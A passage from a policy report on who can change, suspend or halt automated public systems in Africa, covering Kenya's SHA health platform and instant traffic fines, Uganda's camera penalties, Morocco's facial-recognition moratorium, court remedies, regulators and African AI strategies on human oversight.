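According to Mwananchi's *SHA storm*, when members asked why the report had not recommended ending the contract, Gathungu replied that the decision was theirs. Auditors in Kenya can expose a bad contract term but cannot rewrite it. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Auditor-General's Summary Report on National Government 2024/2025* (2026) says many findings recur every year. The finance minister can penalise public bodies that ignore audit findings, but the summary report says nobody enforces these sanctions.

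By January 2026 it had become difficult to stop using the platform. Kioko Kilukumi, a lawyer for the government, told the High Court that suspending it would cause a national healthcare crisis (Gitonga, 2026, *Government raises fears of crisis if Sh104b Ruto-Adani health deal is cancelled*). Kilukumi was defending the contract and had reason to stress the danger, but hospitals had depended on the platform for 15 months, and the government did not claim to have a replacement ready.

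### Who could have changed the setting on Tuesday?

The official answer would be SHA, perhaps with the Digital Health Agency's help. In a joint statement in July 2026, the two bodies said that SHA reviews, approves and pays claims, that the agency provides the digital infrastructure, and that no private company controls money meant for hospitals (Adhiambo, 2026, *SHA, DHA clarify Taifa Care claims and payment process*).

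Francis Atwoli, who leads Kenya's trade union federation, had given a very different account a year earlier. In allAfrica's *Atwoli Says SHA Should Be Granted Full Control of its IT System* (2025), he says the agency and the ministry controlled the software, leaving SHA with no say over which claims were authentic or whom to pay. The federation has a seat on SHA's board, so he was well placed to know, though the unions also wanted SHA to have more power over their members' contributions.

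Neither source says who holds the administrator accounts, and no public document appears to. Florence's wait would depend on who can change the minimum. If it is an ordinary setting and an SHA official has the right account, the official could change it in minutes. If only the Digital Health Agency has such accounts, SHA would have to ask another public body. If a programmer wrote the minimum into the code, the consortium or one of its subcontractors would probably have to change it, test the new version and install it.

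Two breakdowns show how many organisations may need to act when a system fails. On 1 March 2026 a failure stopped hospitals from getting the approval they need before certain treatments. SHA's chief executive announced the problem and apologised, but its technicians had to work with the Digital Health Agency to find the cause, as allAfrica's *System Failure At SHA Halts Critical Healthcare Approvals Services Nationwide* reported. After an earlier failure, another company, Savannah Informatics, stepped in to stabilise the claims system, according to Mwananchi. Apeiro was originally responsible for providing the claims portal. Repairing a fault is different from changing a rule, so these incidents are only indirect evidence about the appeal threshold.

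Logs could settle the question afterwards. The Digital Health Agency said in May 2026 that its logs identify the facility, device and person behind any transaction, according to Nairobi Leo's *Gov't Speaks on Alleged Unauthorized Access to Kenyans' Health Data*. But the agency was answering a complaint about access to patients' information, and did not say whether the logs also record changes to settings or whether the consortium's own technicians could alter the logs.

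The Ministry of Health (2025) lists a grievance and appeals system among the platform's functions, along with reviewing claims and flagging fraud. A family disputing what the software did may therefore have to complain through the same software, and a failure like the one in March could block both the treatment and the complaint. SHA could avoid this by accepting appeals on paper and having an official record the result later.

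### Records and software that other bodies run

Sometimes an agency cannot correct an error because another public body holds the record. The Digital Health Agency's *Kenya Client Registry* describes how registration for Social Health Authority (SHA) insurance draws on the national population register, the National Registration Bureau and Safaricom's customer records. If the bureau has recorded a woman's birth date incorrectly, SHA cannot correct the bureau's entry. It can accept other evidence for its own purposes, but only if its software lets someone enter a different date.

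A department can also lack control of a system it is responsible for. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs, for example, said it could not separate marking identity numbers from blocking them. It made little difference to the people affected whether the department was unwilling or unable to do so.

Moving the work from a private contractor to a state one may not help, because a department waiting for a public supplier has no more practical control than one waiting for a company. South Africa has a State Information Technology Agency to supply other departments, but the Auditor-General found that its slow procurement and missed service targets had affected their access to essential IT services, according to The Citizen's *State spends billions but IT systems still failing*. Some departments asked for permission to buy elsewhere. The article does not link the agency to the blocked identity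 numbers.

### Foreign cloud providers

Many African systems run on computers that foreign companies own. *AI Governance in Developing Economies*, a working paper by Kholiswa Malindini of the University of the Witwatersrand, compares South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. According to the Mail & Guardian, the paper finds that foreign vendors, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and Huawei, control 80% to 90% of cloud infrastructure in the four countries.

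That share covers the whole market, so it does not show how much government software depends on these companies. The newspaper also writes that every national data register is on foreign servers. According to Mwakilishi, Kenya's health minister disputes this for health data, saying it is on a "sovereign cloud" inside the country.

The location of the servers also matters less for a decision like Florence's than the newspaper suggests. A cloud company can raise its prices, suspend an account or have an outage that takes a whole service offline. It does not normally choose the minimum premium that people may dispute, because its customer controls the software running on its machines. Keeping the data in Nairobi would not help SHA if the consortium had the only administrator password. Dependence on foreign clouds mainly makes it harder for an agency to keep a system running or move it elsewhere.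 An agency can reduce that risk by keeping a usable copy of its data and testing whether another provider can run the software.

### Donors and treasuries

Donors have the most influence while officials are choosing a method. American aid helped pay for the design of Kenya's means test, but the government did not have to follow outside advice. A donor has much more control if it can withhold the next payment unless the agency keeps a particular formula. There is no public evidence that anyone imposed such a condition in Kenya.

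Funding can also come with terms about data. A KSh 208 billion health agreement between Kenya and the United States includes data sharing, and campaigners have challenged it in the High Court. allAfrica's *Court Blocks Cofek Bid to Withdraw US-Kenya Health Data Case* reported that Justice Nyaundi refused to let the Consumer Federation of Kenya withdraw its petition because courts must keep control of public interest cases. Foreign access to health records raises privacy questions, but it would not by itself let a donor decide what a family pays.

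Treasuries have more lasting power because they set the budget every year. For example, a government with KSh 12 billion for a grant of KSh 1,000 a month can pay one million people for a year. If two million qualify, the agency must find more money, pay each person less, pay late or tighten the rules until only half still qualify. The budget can therefore restrict eligibility even if the treasury never mentions it. South Africa's treasury reportedly went further by tying the grant agency's operating budget to means tests.

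A treasury can also limit a programme without changing its rules, as happened in Kenya. The Office of the Auditor-General found that the State Department for Medical Services received KSh 80.7 billion of the KSh 105.6 billion in its final budget for the 2023/24 financial year. The free maternity programme got KSh 2 billion of its KSh 4.1 billion. The shortfall did not change who qualified on paper, but a reviewer who confirmed a woman's eligibility could not supply the missing money.

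Governments have to limit spending, and elected ministers should set those limits. But it is a problem when a spending limit is presented to the public as a technical fact about a database or a score. A refused applicant then has to dispute the score with an agency that cannot pay more people, because the ministry that set the limit does not hear appeals.

Kenya tried to pay for the health platform through fees. The consortium's original proposal included charges of 2.5% on members' contributions and 5% on hospitals' claims, and projected KSh 111 billion in revenue over ten years. The current charge is 2% of each approved claim, up to KSh 5,000. For this charge alone to recover KSh 104.8 billion in ten years, approved claims would have to average at least KSh 524 billion a year, about five times the State Department's 2023/24 budget. So either the government is also paying in other ways,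 or the consortium is unlikely to recover its investment.

Even the 2% charge may not last. In November 2026 Justice Reuben Nyakundi held it unconstitutional because the government had introduced it without adequate public participation, according to allAfrica's *High Court Declares 2pc Hims Fee Deducted From Sha Unconstitutional* (2026). He left it in place for 120 days so that the government could repeat the process properly. If the charge expires in late March 2027 without a replacement, the consortium will probably seek money from the national budget, which would give the Treasury more influence over the platform.

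### What contractors contribute

Governments have good reasons to hire companies. The Kenyan government's spokesperson, Charles Owino, said the platform would connect more than 6,000 health facilities. In Radio Generation's *Gov't defends Sh104.8bn Digital Health project amid court challenge over 2% levy*, Owino explains that the consortium supplies the computers, hosting, security, training and repairs, and bears the risk of breakdowns. A newly formed agency could hardly have done this alone. Skills are scarcer elsewhere. A study of six Central African countries, which the Mail & Guardian also describes, found that 68% of public administrators lacked basic digital skills.

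Hiring a contractor did not guarantee a working system in Kenya. Apparently in early 2025, an association of private hospitals said 89% of hospitals had reported that the claims portal was not working, according to People Daily. The association's members were owed money, so they had reason to complain loudly, but Savannah Informatics' emergency work suggests the problem was real. The government might have had just as much trouble building its own portal.

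After dependence on outside companies disrupted welfare payments, the Indian state of Kerala trained police officers and administrators to write software and used open-source code, which anyone may inspect and change. The Mail & Guardian takes this example from a working paper by Ashwin Varghese. Kerala could train its staff at a public digital university, but a ministry without a similar institution would need years to catch up.

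A quicker remedy is to let the company run the system while the agency controls its rules. The contract could give agency officials accounts that let them change thresholds and suspend automated refusals, and require the company to make any other lawful change by a fixed deadline. It could also guarantee the agency a full copy of its data and the company's help in moving to a replacement. The company could keep ownership of its code. It would reasonably want payment for extra work and protection from blame when an official's change causes a fault.

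But an agency needs skilled people to negotiate such terms and use them. Kenya's separate contracts for hospital equipment, which someone in government had to approve, suggest that these skills can be lacking. The Office of the Auditor-General found that for nine services the suppliers' share was more than 100% of the revenue, so a hospital would lose money each time it provided one. An agency that cannot yet run its own platform still needs a few employees who can read the contract, use the administrator accounts and check that the company has made the changes they ordered.

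## The power to halt a system

It would probably take an employee with the right administrator account only minutes to stop a benefits program from issuing refusals. To halt it lawfully, the agency needs an order from someone authorized to give one. It also needs another way to pay people, because they are the first to suffer when a payment system stops.

### Degrees of halting

Suppose a program handles 1,000 applications a month for a grant of R370. It approves 900 and refuses 100, 40 of them wrongly. If the agency shuts the program down and has nothing to replace it, 900 people lose their money and the 40 wrongly refused still get nothing. If the agency stops only the refusals, it pays all 1,000, including 60 who do not qualify. Paying those 60 costs R22,200 a month, and the cost would grow once people learned that nobody was being refused.

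| Degree of halt | What stops | What continues | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new uses | Extension to new people, places or purposes | Everything already running | People whom the system has already harmed get no relief |
| Stop adverse decisions | Refusals, fines or suspensions | Approvals and data collection | Some people escape a refusal or fine that was correct |
| Revert to an earlier version | The latest rule or model | The service, under the older rule | The older version may have its own faults, and the agency must have kept it |
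| Shut down | Every function | Only the fallback, if there is one | Everyone loses the service if there is no fallback |

A fallback is whatever the agency uses to make decisions while the system is off. A grant agency could pay everyone it paid last month, which needs hardly any staff but leaves new applicants waiting. Clerks could take over a small programme, though not one with millions of monthly checks. Traffic cameras are much easier to do without, because police officers and magistrates dealt with speeding before there were cameras.

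Arthur Sidney, an American lawyer who advises on AI policy, told Imminent that very few institutions have stopped an AI system they bought. His clearest example was a Dutch welfare fraud program that a court in The Hague found unlawful in 2020. African ministers, regulators and judges have halted automated or biometric systems several times since 2019, mostly when the systems were new or had a working alternative.

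| Who can halt | Legal instrument | Documented case | Speed | Independence from the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister or agency head | An instruction or public notice | Uganda's automated traffic penalties, 2025 | Days | None |
| Data protection authority | A decision restricting the use of personal data | Morocco's facial recognition moratorium, 2019 | Days to take effect | Depends on who appoints and funds it |
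| Court | An interim order, or a final judgment | Kenya's traffic fines (2026) and Huduma identity card (2021) | Three days for the interim order, almost 11 months for the judgment | Usually the greatest, but someone has to sue |
| Parliament | Annulling regulations, changing the law or withholding money | Kenya's Senate annulled three sets of transport regulations in 2026, none of them about automation | Usually months | Depends on the government's majority |

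### Uganda's minister suspends automated penalties

Uganda's automated Express Penalty System fined motorists using cameras that read number plates. Many drivers complained of receiving several fines, sometimes totalling 600,000 shillings (about $165) for one vehicle, according to New Vision. On 11 June 2025 officials met taxi operators, airport taxi drivers and representatives of truck drivers. The works and transport ministry then suspended the system from 12 June to 12 July, as Sabasaba Updates' *Government announces One Month Suspension for Controversial Traffic Penalty System* (2025) reported.

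Uganda suspended its automated traffic fines soon after they began, but exactly how soon is unclear. Nymynet's *Uganda Suspends EPS Auto Traffic Fine System for Review* (2025) dates the launch to 8 June, only days before the suspension. But allAfrica's *Uganda* describes weeks of pressure from road users, which suggests that the fines had started earlier.

The minister, Edward Katumba Wamala, said that the agencies needed the month to fix gaps in the regulation and the system. In the statement quoted by New Vision (2025), he promised that the government would check disputed fines, review the regulation and explain the rules to the public. He did not need to prove that anyone had broken the law, so ministers can act on early complaints before a court would have enough evidence to rule.

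A minister who can suspend a system without anyone's approval can usually restart it the same way. Katumba set an end date for the suspension, and the same ministry would judge whether the agencies had fixed the problems. Complaints from organised transport operators, whom a minister can meet in one afternoon, probably also helped bring about the suspension. Applicants refused a small grant, like Brenda Mtshali in Soweto, are scattered and have much less influence.

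### Morocco's regulator stops new facial recognition

Morocco's data protection authority, the CNDP, adopted a moratorium on facial recognition on 30 August 2019, and it took effect on 2 September. It applied to public and private organisations and was to last seven months while the CNDP consulted officials, companies, civil society and experts, according to Biometric Update's *Morocco places moratorium on facial recognition, California limits police use* (2019).

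In March 2020 the CNDP extended the moratorium to the end of the year but allowed trials case by case, according to Biometric Update's *Morocco extends facial recognition moratorium to year-end, proposes biometric authentication service* (2020). During the pandemic, banks asked to use facial recognition so that customers could open accounts from home, and the commission agreed on 23 April. CNDP's *Délibération n°D-108-EUS/2020* (2020) required each bank to obtain authorisation first and to design its system so that it could later switch to a national identity-checking service. The commission had strong reservations about companies building their own biometric databases, some of them hosted abroad.

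In July Morocco's data protection authority made a similar exception for welfare bodies that wanted to check that beneficiaries were still alive. Each body again had to apply for authorisation, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometric authentication for social welfare approved by Morocco's data protection authority* (2020). This was useful because elderly pensioners might otherwise have had to visit an office during an epidemic.

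The moratorium ended after 16 months with a decision on 30 December 2020 that permits facial recognition with the commission's prior authorisation (Digital Policy Alert, *Morocco*). The commission thus used the halt to set up a permanent licensing rule. CNDP (2022) was still telling users to follow these decisions.

It is harder to show that the moratorium restrained the state. The exceptions concerned banks and welfare bodies, and none of these decisions mentions a police system that the CNDP shut down. In March 2025 the CNDP opened hearings on video surveillance, and Morocco World News reported that facial recognition in public spaces still raised questions about necessity and acceptability. The moratorium shows that a regulator can stop new uses nationwide, but not that it can make a security agency turn off its cameras.

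### The Kenyan courts and Huduma Namba

Kenya's government began building a national biometric database in early 2019. The scheme, called Huduma Namba, would give everyone a number needed for schooling, housing and health care. Two human rights bodies and the Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members often struggle to get identity documents, challenged the scheme.

In April 2019 Kenya's High Court made an interim order, which applies until the court decides the case. *High Court of Kenya suspends implementation of biometric ID system* (Cullen, 2020) reports that the order let the government keep collecting data but barred it from making registration compulsory. Officials reportedly registered almost 40 million people during April and May. The order protected people who did not want to register, but the database already existed by the time the judges ruled on the scheme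 itself.

In that judgment, delivered on 30 January 2020, the court found that collecting DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes violated the right to privacy, and it halted the scheme until the government had an adequate legal framework for it. The judges accepted, in the text published by Kenya Law (2020), that a biometric register needs biometric data and that its stated benefits were in the public interest. The Government of Kenya (2020) said that the court had vindicated it on most issues and that it would now put the necessary rules in place.

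On 18 November 2020 the government announced the rollout of the Huduma Card, which is based on the same database. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional research group, and the law professor Yash Pal Ghai sued within a week. On 14 October 2021, in *Republic v Mucheru*, Judge Ngaah of the High Court of Kenya quashed the rollout because the government had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, and ordered it to do so before processing data and issuing cards.

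Quashing cancels a decision, so it is legally a stronger remedy than an interim order. But here it came 11 months after the announcement, when people already had cards. The government asked the Court of Appeal to suspend the order requiring the assessment. The judges refused, partly because the government was already complying, and said that no such order could "undo what has already been done". The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety* puts the project's cost at KSh 10.6 billion.

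The order also left the government a way to restart the rollout. Ngaah's ground for quashing it would no longer apply once officials had written an adequate assessment. That is reasonable if the assessment leads officials to change the system, but a government could also treat it as a formality.

### Kenya's automated traffic fines

Kenya's traffic fines system shows how fast a court can act and how hard it is to know whether a halt has worked. President William Ruto ordered the system on 2 March 2026, and the National Transport and Safety Authority (NTSA) launched it on 9 March. Cameras read number plates, and software texted drivers fines of KSh 500 to 10,000, payable within seven days. *Kenya dispatch* (Griffins, 2026) reports that the NTSA wanted to reduce corruption by removing direct contact between drivers and police, and to relieve crowded courts.

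A driver, Kennedy Maingi Mutwiri, asked Kenya's High Court to suspend the NTSA's camera-based instant traffic fines, arguing that the system gave the agency excessive powers. *Court declines to suspend NTSA's new camera-based instant traffic fines* (Ole Tenges, 2026) reported on 10 March that the court had refused. Two days later, in a separate case brought by the group Sheria Mtaani and the lawyer Shadrack Wambui, Judge Bahati Mwamuye temporarily halted the system. Whether a court halts a system can therefore depend on who sues, what they argue and which judge hears the case.

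Sheria Mtaani argued that the NTSA was punishing drivers without a hearing, and that an algorithm alone made the decision, contrary to section 35 of the Data Protection Act. Mwamuye did not rule on these arguments. To make an interim order, a judge in Kenya generally needs only an arguable case, a risk of harm that would be hard to undo by the time the case is decided, and a public interest in acting now.

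The order, as quoted in Law and Power Kenya's *High Court stops enforcement of NTSA automated fine system* (2026), barred the NTSA and anyone acting with it from "issuing, generating, demanding or enforcing" penalties produced by automated systems. Because the order covered the function, the NTSA could not have avoided it by moving the work to a contractor or renaming the program.

On 27 March the NTSA withdrew the notice that had announced the launch. Its director general, Nashon Kondiwa, then swore that "there is presently no operational Instant Fines Management System", according to Capital FM's *NTSA Tells Court Case on Instant Fines System Is Now Moot* (2026). *NTSA asks court to drop instant fines case* (Gichigi, 2026) reported that the agency asked the court to end the case because events had overtaken it. If the case had ended then, the temporary order would normally have ended with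 it, and the NTSA could have launched again without restriction. The agency launched a revised system on 1 June.

Under the new version, drivers could admit an offence and pay, or dispute it in court. Police officers could also hand out the notices at the roadside, so some of the fines might now involve a person.

Two judges had made further orders on 29 May, three days before the relaunch. Mwamuye, hearing a new petition, let the fines continue but required the NTSA to "record and maintain detailed information" on every payment, as Dawan Africa's *Court orders NTSA to preserve records on instant traffic fines* (2026) reported. These records would make refunds possible if the drivers won. In the town of Kerugoya, Judge Dennis Kizito suspended a 21-year partnership between the NTSA and Pesa Print, a company that was to supply the fines system and new driving licences, according to Citizen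 Digital's *High Court suspends NTSA smart driving licence, automated fines system* (2026).

Kondiwa read the court orders narrowly. In June the director general said that the rules on minor offences were still in force and that police could enforce them with their own app and the cameras that two road agencies had already installed. Radio Generation's *Senate seeks clarity on traffic cameras and NTSA's automated fines* (2026) describes this as a distinction between the rules and the planned expansion with a private partner. That distinction fits Kizito's order, which concerned the partnership, better than Mwamuye's March order, which covered automated penalties regardless of who owned the cameras. The Standard (2026) reported that the NTSA had asked to vary the March order and that the judge declined to do so without hearing both sides.

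The Road Safety Association of Kenya asked a court in August to hold the NTSA in contempt for ignoring Kizito's order. The association said it had emailed the order to the agency on 30 May, before the relaunch, and delivered it by hand on 2 June. Walter (2026) reported in *NTSA faces contempt charge for defying court order suspending automated fines system* that the courts had extended the order until November.

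Even the NTSA gave conflicting accounts of whether the system was running. Its director of road safety, Andrew Kiplagat, said on television that instant fines were "not happening" because of court cases and might return on 26 November, as allAfrica reported. That day, Kondiwa announced that the NTSA would suspend at least 300,000 driving licences over instant fines that drivers had neither paid nor contested. Those fines must have gone out earlier, but police officers may have issued some of them at the roadside, so the figure alone doesn't prove that the agency defied either judge. Still, a driver who received a text message in October would have had trouble finding out whether to pay.

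The High Court dismissed the association's case in late November, according to KBC's *Court suspends NTSA’s move to revoke driving licenses for 300,000 motorists* (2026). On 2 December a transport tribunal nevertheless barred the NTSA from suspending licences over unpaid instant fines until a hearing on 9 December. The order did not apply to the cameras or the fines themselves. The tribunal had heard only the applicants, which is common in urgent cases and is one reason such orders last only a short time.

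A serious argument against all these halts is that they may stop a system that prevents harm. If Kenya's cameras deter speeding, stopping them could lead to more deaths. Kenya counted 4,613 road deaths by 16 November 2026, 375 more than in the same period of 2025, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Tribunal Pauses 300,000 Licence Bans* (2026). These figures don't show whether the cameras save lives, because the cameras were running for at least part of the year and many other things affect road deaths. Still, a judge needs to weigh the risk of more deaths as well as the risk of wrong fines.

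Financial losses are easier to put right afterwards. The association alleges that the NTSA wants about KSh 30 billion from motorists, which would take at least three million fines even if each were for KSh 10,000. The NTSA says it detected 1.7 million violations in 30 days, so the figure is possible. Mwamuye's payment records would matter a great deal if a court ordered refunds on that scale.

### Parliament

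Parliaments can halt a system by removing its legal basis or its funding. In July 2026 Kenya's Senate annulled regulations on school transport, vehicle inspection and commercial vehicles because of concerns that the public had too little say in them, allAfrica reported. The transport ministry then had to negotiate with Senate leaders to revive the regulations.

None of these regulations governed automated decisions, but the Senate's method would work against a system that depends on a particular regulation. Kenya's instant fines rest partly on rules from 2016 and partly on the Traffic Act, so senators alone could not remove the fines' whole legal basis. A Senate committee questioned Kondiwa about the fines on 8 October but was still trying to find out how the system worked. There appears to be no documented case of an African parliament switching off an automated system.

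Legislators are better placed than judges to decide whether a country should have such a system at all, and they do not have to wait for someone to sue. But annulling a regulation removes its sound rules along with the faulty one. Where the governing party controls the chamber, members may also be reluctant to stop a project the president ordered.

### Why judges keep faulty systems running

A court that finds a system unlawful can end it immediately, but judges often choose a milder remedy. One is suspended invalidity, in which the judge declares a rule invalid but delays the effect so that the government can replace it. Another is a structural interdict, which lets the judge supervise the repairs, as in the March 2026 ruling on Kenya's health insurance. A judge can also combine the two.

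Justice Reuben Nyakundi did much the same in the ruling of 24 November 2026 on the fee that pays for Kenya's digital health platform, though that case was about a charge, not an automated decision. Officials had consulted the public on the regulations in general, but never on the amount of the fee. Nyakundi found this "fatal to the fee in its present form", according to Pulse Kenya's *High Court Declares 2% SHA Claims Deduction Unconstitutional* (2026).

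The judge still gave the government 120 days to correct the fee because the platform processes about 26,000 claims a day, and suddenly losing the fee revenue could have disrupted hospitals and their patients, allAfrica reported. During that time the government must consult the public, explain how it calculated the fee and send the court monthly progress reports. If it does not lawfully replace the fee by then, the fee lapses automatically.

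That automatic end is valuable because court deadlines tend to slip. South Africa's High Court, for example, extended its deadline for Home Affairs over blocked identity numbers. A government asking for more time can argue that a refusal would cause disorder. Under Nyakundi's order, delay instead puts the government at a disadvantage, though it could still ask for an extension.

Suspended invalidity also leaves past losses uncompensated. Nyakundi refused to order refunds, reasoning that the hospitals had received a service for their money, that the regulation had been presumed valid, and that reversing hundreds of thousands of deductions would be out of proportion to a procedural fault. This reasoning would be harder to accept for a family that had overpaid for insurance because of a wrong estimate, since the fault would then lie in the amount itself.

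A system becomes harder for a judge to stop as more people depend on it. A ministry that launches first and consults later may therefore be safer from the courts than one that waits. Interim orders are the main protection against this, because a judge can make them before people rely on the system. But petitioners need quick and competent lawyers to get one. In August 2026 the court refused an interim order suspending the health fee because the petitioners had not properly filed a supporting affidavit, Pulse Kenya reported, and the deductions continued.

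Judges also have good reasons to hesitate early in a case. They have heard little evidence, sometimes from only one side, and may stop a system that would have turned out to be lawful. The case for an early order is stronger when a later judgment could not repair the harm. A court can refund a traffic fine with interest if someone has kept records, but repaying a wrongly refused grant comes too late for a family that needed the money for food months earlier. Shutting down the whole grant system would cause the same kind of harm to everyone it pays, so it is usually better to order the agency to stop only the refusals or to accept other evidence.

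An appeal can keep even a carefully designed remedy from taking effect. South Africa's distress grant still uses the bank check because the government's appeal automatically suspended the ruling against it. In the Huduma Card case, Kenya's government had to ask the Court of Appeal for a suspension and did not get one. The same judgment can therefore protect people immediately in one country but only after the appeals end in another.

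### Regulators and their own governments

A data protection authority does not need to wait for a lawsuit, and it could in principle act faster than a court and with more technical knowledge. Whether it will act against a ministry depends partly on who appoints its head, who pays for its staff and what happened the last time it tried.

Kenya's Huduma Card case is discouraging. President Uhuru Kenyatta had appointed the first Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, only days before the petitioners sued. Kassait joined the case and objected that the petitioners should have complained to her office first. Vellum's *What next for Huduma Cards* argues that the office could not handle complaints at that time. It also reports the lawyer Waikwa Wanyoike's point that the court could hardly have told 36 million people to complain one by one.

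Kassait's position was also inconsistent. As commissioner, Kassait argued that the Data Protection Act did not apply retroactively to the government's earlier collection of data, but relied on the complaints procedure in the same Act. Judge Ngaah said that Kassait had to choose between the two. Kassait may only have been defending the role of a new office, and nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone in government told Kassait what to argue. But if Kassait had won, the rollout would have continued while an office with hardly any capacity considered the complaint.

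Ngaah partly agreed with the commissioner. He ruled that Ghai, whose data the government held, should have complained to the commissioner's office first or asked the court for an exemption. The Katiba Institute had no personal data in the system, so it could not use the complaint procedure and could go straight to court. An organisation is therefore better placed to sue to halt a Kenyan system than a person whom the system harmed.

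Morocco's commission acted more boldly, though its formal independence looks limited. It describes itself as one of the national good-governance institutions established "under the aegis of" the king (CNDP 2020), and the prime minister approved its internal rules. Someone who thought it too timid with the security services would have difficulty getting help from another institution. Privacy International's *State of Privacy Morocco* finds that the judiciary lacks strong independence and that the intelligence services face no public scrutiny.

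Nigeria's commission has the president's public backing, but few of its compliance audits come from the public sector. Any fine on a ministry would probably be small and paid from public money, so an order to stop using the data would put more pressure on the ministry.

South Africa's Information Regulator has more legal protection. Under POPIA it answers to the National Assembly, which also recommends its members to the president for appointment. In July 2023 it fined the Department of Justice R5 million for not complying with an enforcement notice issued after a data breach. That case concerned the department's security, and ordering a ministry to halt a system that decides who gets a grant would be a much bigger step. The regulator would have to consider what recipients would live on, and it has a small staff and no power to pay them itself.

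Requiring authorisation in advance avoids much of this difficulty. When Moroccan welfare bodies wanted to check beneficiaries' faces, they needed the commission's authorisation before they started, and a refusal would have left the existing checks in place.

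## What African AI strategies and bills say about human control

Morocco's data protection authority could block organisations from using facial recognition because they needed its permission first. Recent African documents on AI rarely create such a power. The African Union and South Africa's government have both called for human oversight of AI, but neither has clearly said who could overrule a ministry's system or order the ministry to switch it off.

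Most of these documents are strategies or policies, which set out what governments intend to do. They may lead to a bill and eventually a law. Until then, they usually give regulators no power to issue orders and refused applicants no right to enforce in court.

### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's Executive Council endorsed the *Continental AI Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The strategy covers 2025 to 2030 and leaves the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out to member states.

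The strategy comes closest to assigning control when it recommends helping member states set up independent institutions to oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and give people access to "redress and remedy". It does not specify whether enforcement includes ordering a ministry to stop using a system, or whether a remedy includes replacing a wrong decision. A country could therefore follow the recommendation by setting up either an office that writes letters to ministries or a regulator that can shut down their systems.

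The African Union also wants a regional AI Ethics Board to review applications from research groups that want to build new, large-scale AI systems, so the board would not normally review a health ministry's purchase of a means test.

A proposed public register of the AI systems in use in each country would be more useful to refused applicants. It would list who might be affected by each system, any incidents, and how to complain. Researchers such as Kaaniru and Orero would no longer have to rely on anecdotes to find these systems, and people scanned by police cameras could at least learn that the cameras exist.

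The strategy's section on the public sector lists welfare payments, tax collection and policing as promising uses of AI. Its listed actions concern adoption, such as training officials, making procurement friendlier to innovation and starting small experimental projects, and none of them specifies who may stop an experiment that goes wrong.

Governments were supposed to create their governance frameworks in the strategy's first phase, which ends this year. A review is due in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028.

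The African Union's Malabo Convention, a treaty in force since June 2023, restricts some automated decisions. Unlike the newer AI strategy, it legally binds the states that have ratified it.

### "Meaningful human control"

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the continent's main human rights treaty, used stronger language three years before the strategy. In its *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021), it appealed to states to keep all AI with far-reaching consequences for people under "meaningful human control", and it wanted this to become a human rights principle.

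The Commission had used the phrase about weapons in 2015, writing that people should keep meaningful control over any machine that selects human targets or uses force. For weapons, control can mean that a person decides on each attack. Control is much harder to define for South Africa's distress grant, where officials could not properly review each of the millions of monthly checks.

The resolution does not define the phrase, which could mean that a person must control each decision or only that a person must control the system. Under the first reading, almost every automated refusal of a grant violates the principle. Under the second, a minister who can amend the regulations might be enough, even if no official can correct an individual refusal. The second reading is more practical, but it would help Brenda Mtshali very little. A sensible reading would require both someone who can change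 the rule and someone who can correct a case when an applicant objects.

The Commission also urged states to make AI decisions easy for the people affected to understand. But the resolution names no national body to enforce these measures. It committed the Commission to a study of AI and human rights, and the Centre for HumanRights, University of Pretoria, later published the Commission's invitation to comment on a draft.

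### National strategies

In an annex to its strategy, the African Union counted six countries with separate AI strategies in 2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Kenya, South Africa and Uganda were addressing AI alongside other technologies such as blockchain. The annex also listed Kenya and Nigeria among the countries that had taken significant steps towards an AI policy. *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a May 2026 note by the law firm DLA Piper, names Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia among the few African countries that have adopted national AI policies.

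The African Union's summaries suggest that these governments mainly wanted to use AI and build an industry around it. Egypt's 2021 strategy covers AI in government, training, and support for start-ups. Rwanda's 2023 policy aims to make the country "Africa's AI lab and responsible AI champion", and Rwanda has created a centre to support government use of AI. Mauritius bases its approach to regulation on accountability, ethics and inclusiveness, and Benin plans a governance framework.

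The summaries mention no body that could overrule or stop a ministry, but they are only a few lines each and may leave out oversight clauses that the strategies contain. Rwanda's centre has the different job of helping ministries adopt AI, so it may be reluctant to tell them to stop.

A country's AI strategy can be a poor guide to its citizens' rights. In Kenya and Nigeria, for example, data protection laws already let a person refused by a solely automated system ask for a human decision or human intervention. But Glory Madueke interprets Nigeria's plans for a National AI Trust as leaving open who would hear an appeal against the government.

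| Type | Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who can override a government decision | Who can halt a government system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | South Africa's administrative justice and data protection Acts | In force | Courts, usually by setting the decision aside | Courts; the data protection authority, by stopping the use of personal data |
| Law | Kenya's data protection and administrative action Acts | In force | The agency, which must make a new decision on request; courts | Courts |
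| Law | Nigeria's Data Protection Act | In force | The agency, when someone asks for human intervention | Probably the data protection commission, by restricting the use of personal data |
| Treaty | Malabo Convention | In force since June 2023 for states that ratified it | Left to national law | Left to national law |
| Policy | African Union strategy | Endorsed in 2024 | Independent national institutions, with unspecified powers | The same institutions, if governments give them the power |
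| Resolution | African Commission's call for meaningful human control | Adopted in 2021 | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Policy | Egypt's strategy and Rwanda's policy | Adopted | Nobody named in the African Union's summaries | Nobody named in the African Union's summaries |
| Draft policy | South Africa's AI policy | Withdrawn in 2026 | Possibly a new ombudsperson | Nobody named |

### What South Africa proposed

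South Africa's government went into much more detail in the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). It published the draft in the Government Gazette on 10 April 2026 and gave the public until 10 June to comment. The department called the draft a "work-in-progress" and said it had deliberately left some wording open.

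Several proposals would have put people in charge of important decisions. Humans would oversee critical AI decisions, and AI would not replace human judgement, "particularly in critical government functions". Critical systems would have "built-in safety brakes" and always remain under human control. People would be able to deal with a human instead of an AI system where feasible.

The closest thing to a power to halt in the draft is a safety brake, but the department did not say who could use it. The head of an agency, its minister and a new regulator might each assume that the decision was someone else's. A brake that only the supplier's technicians could operate would also seem to satisfy the proposal.

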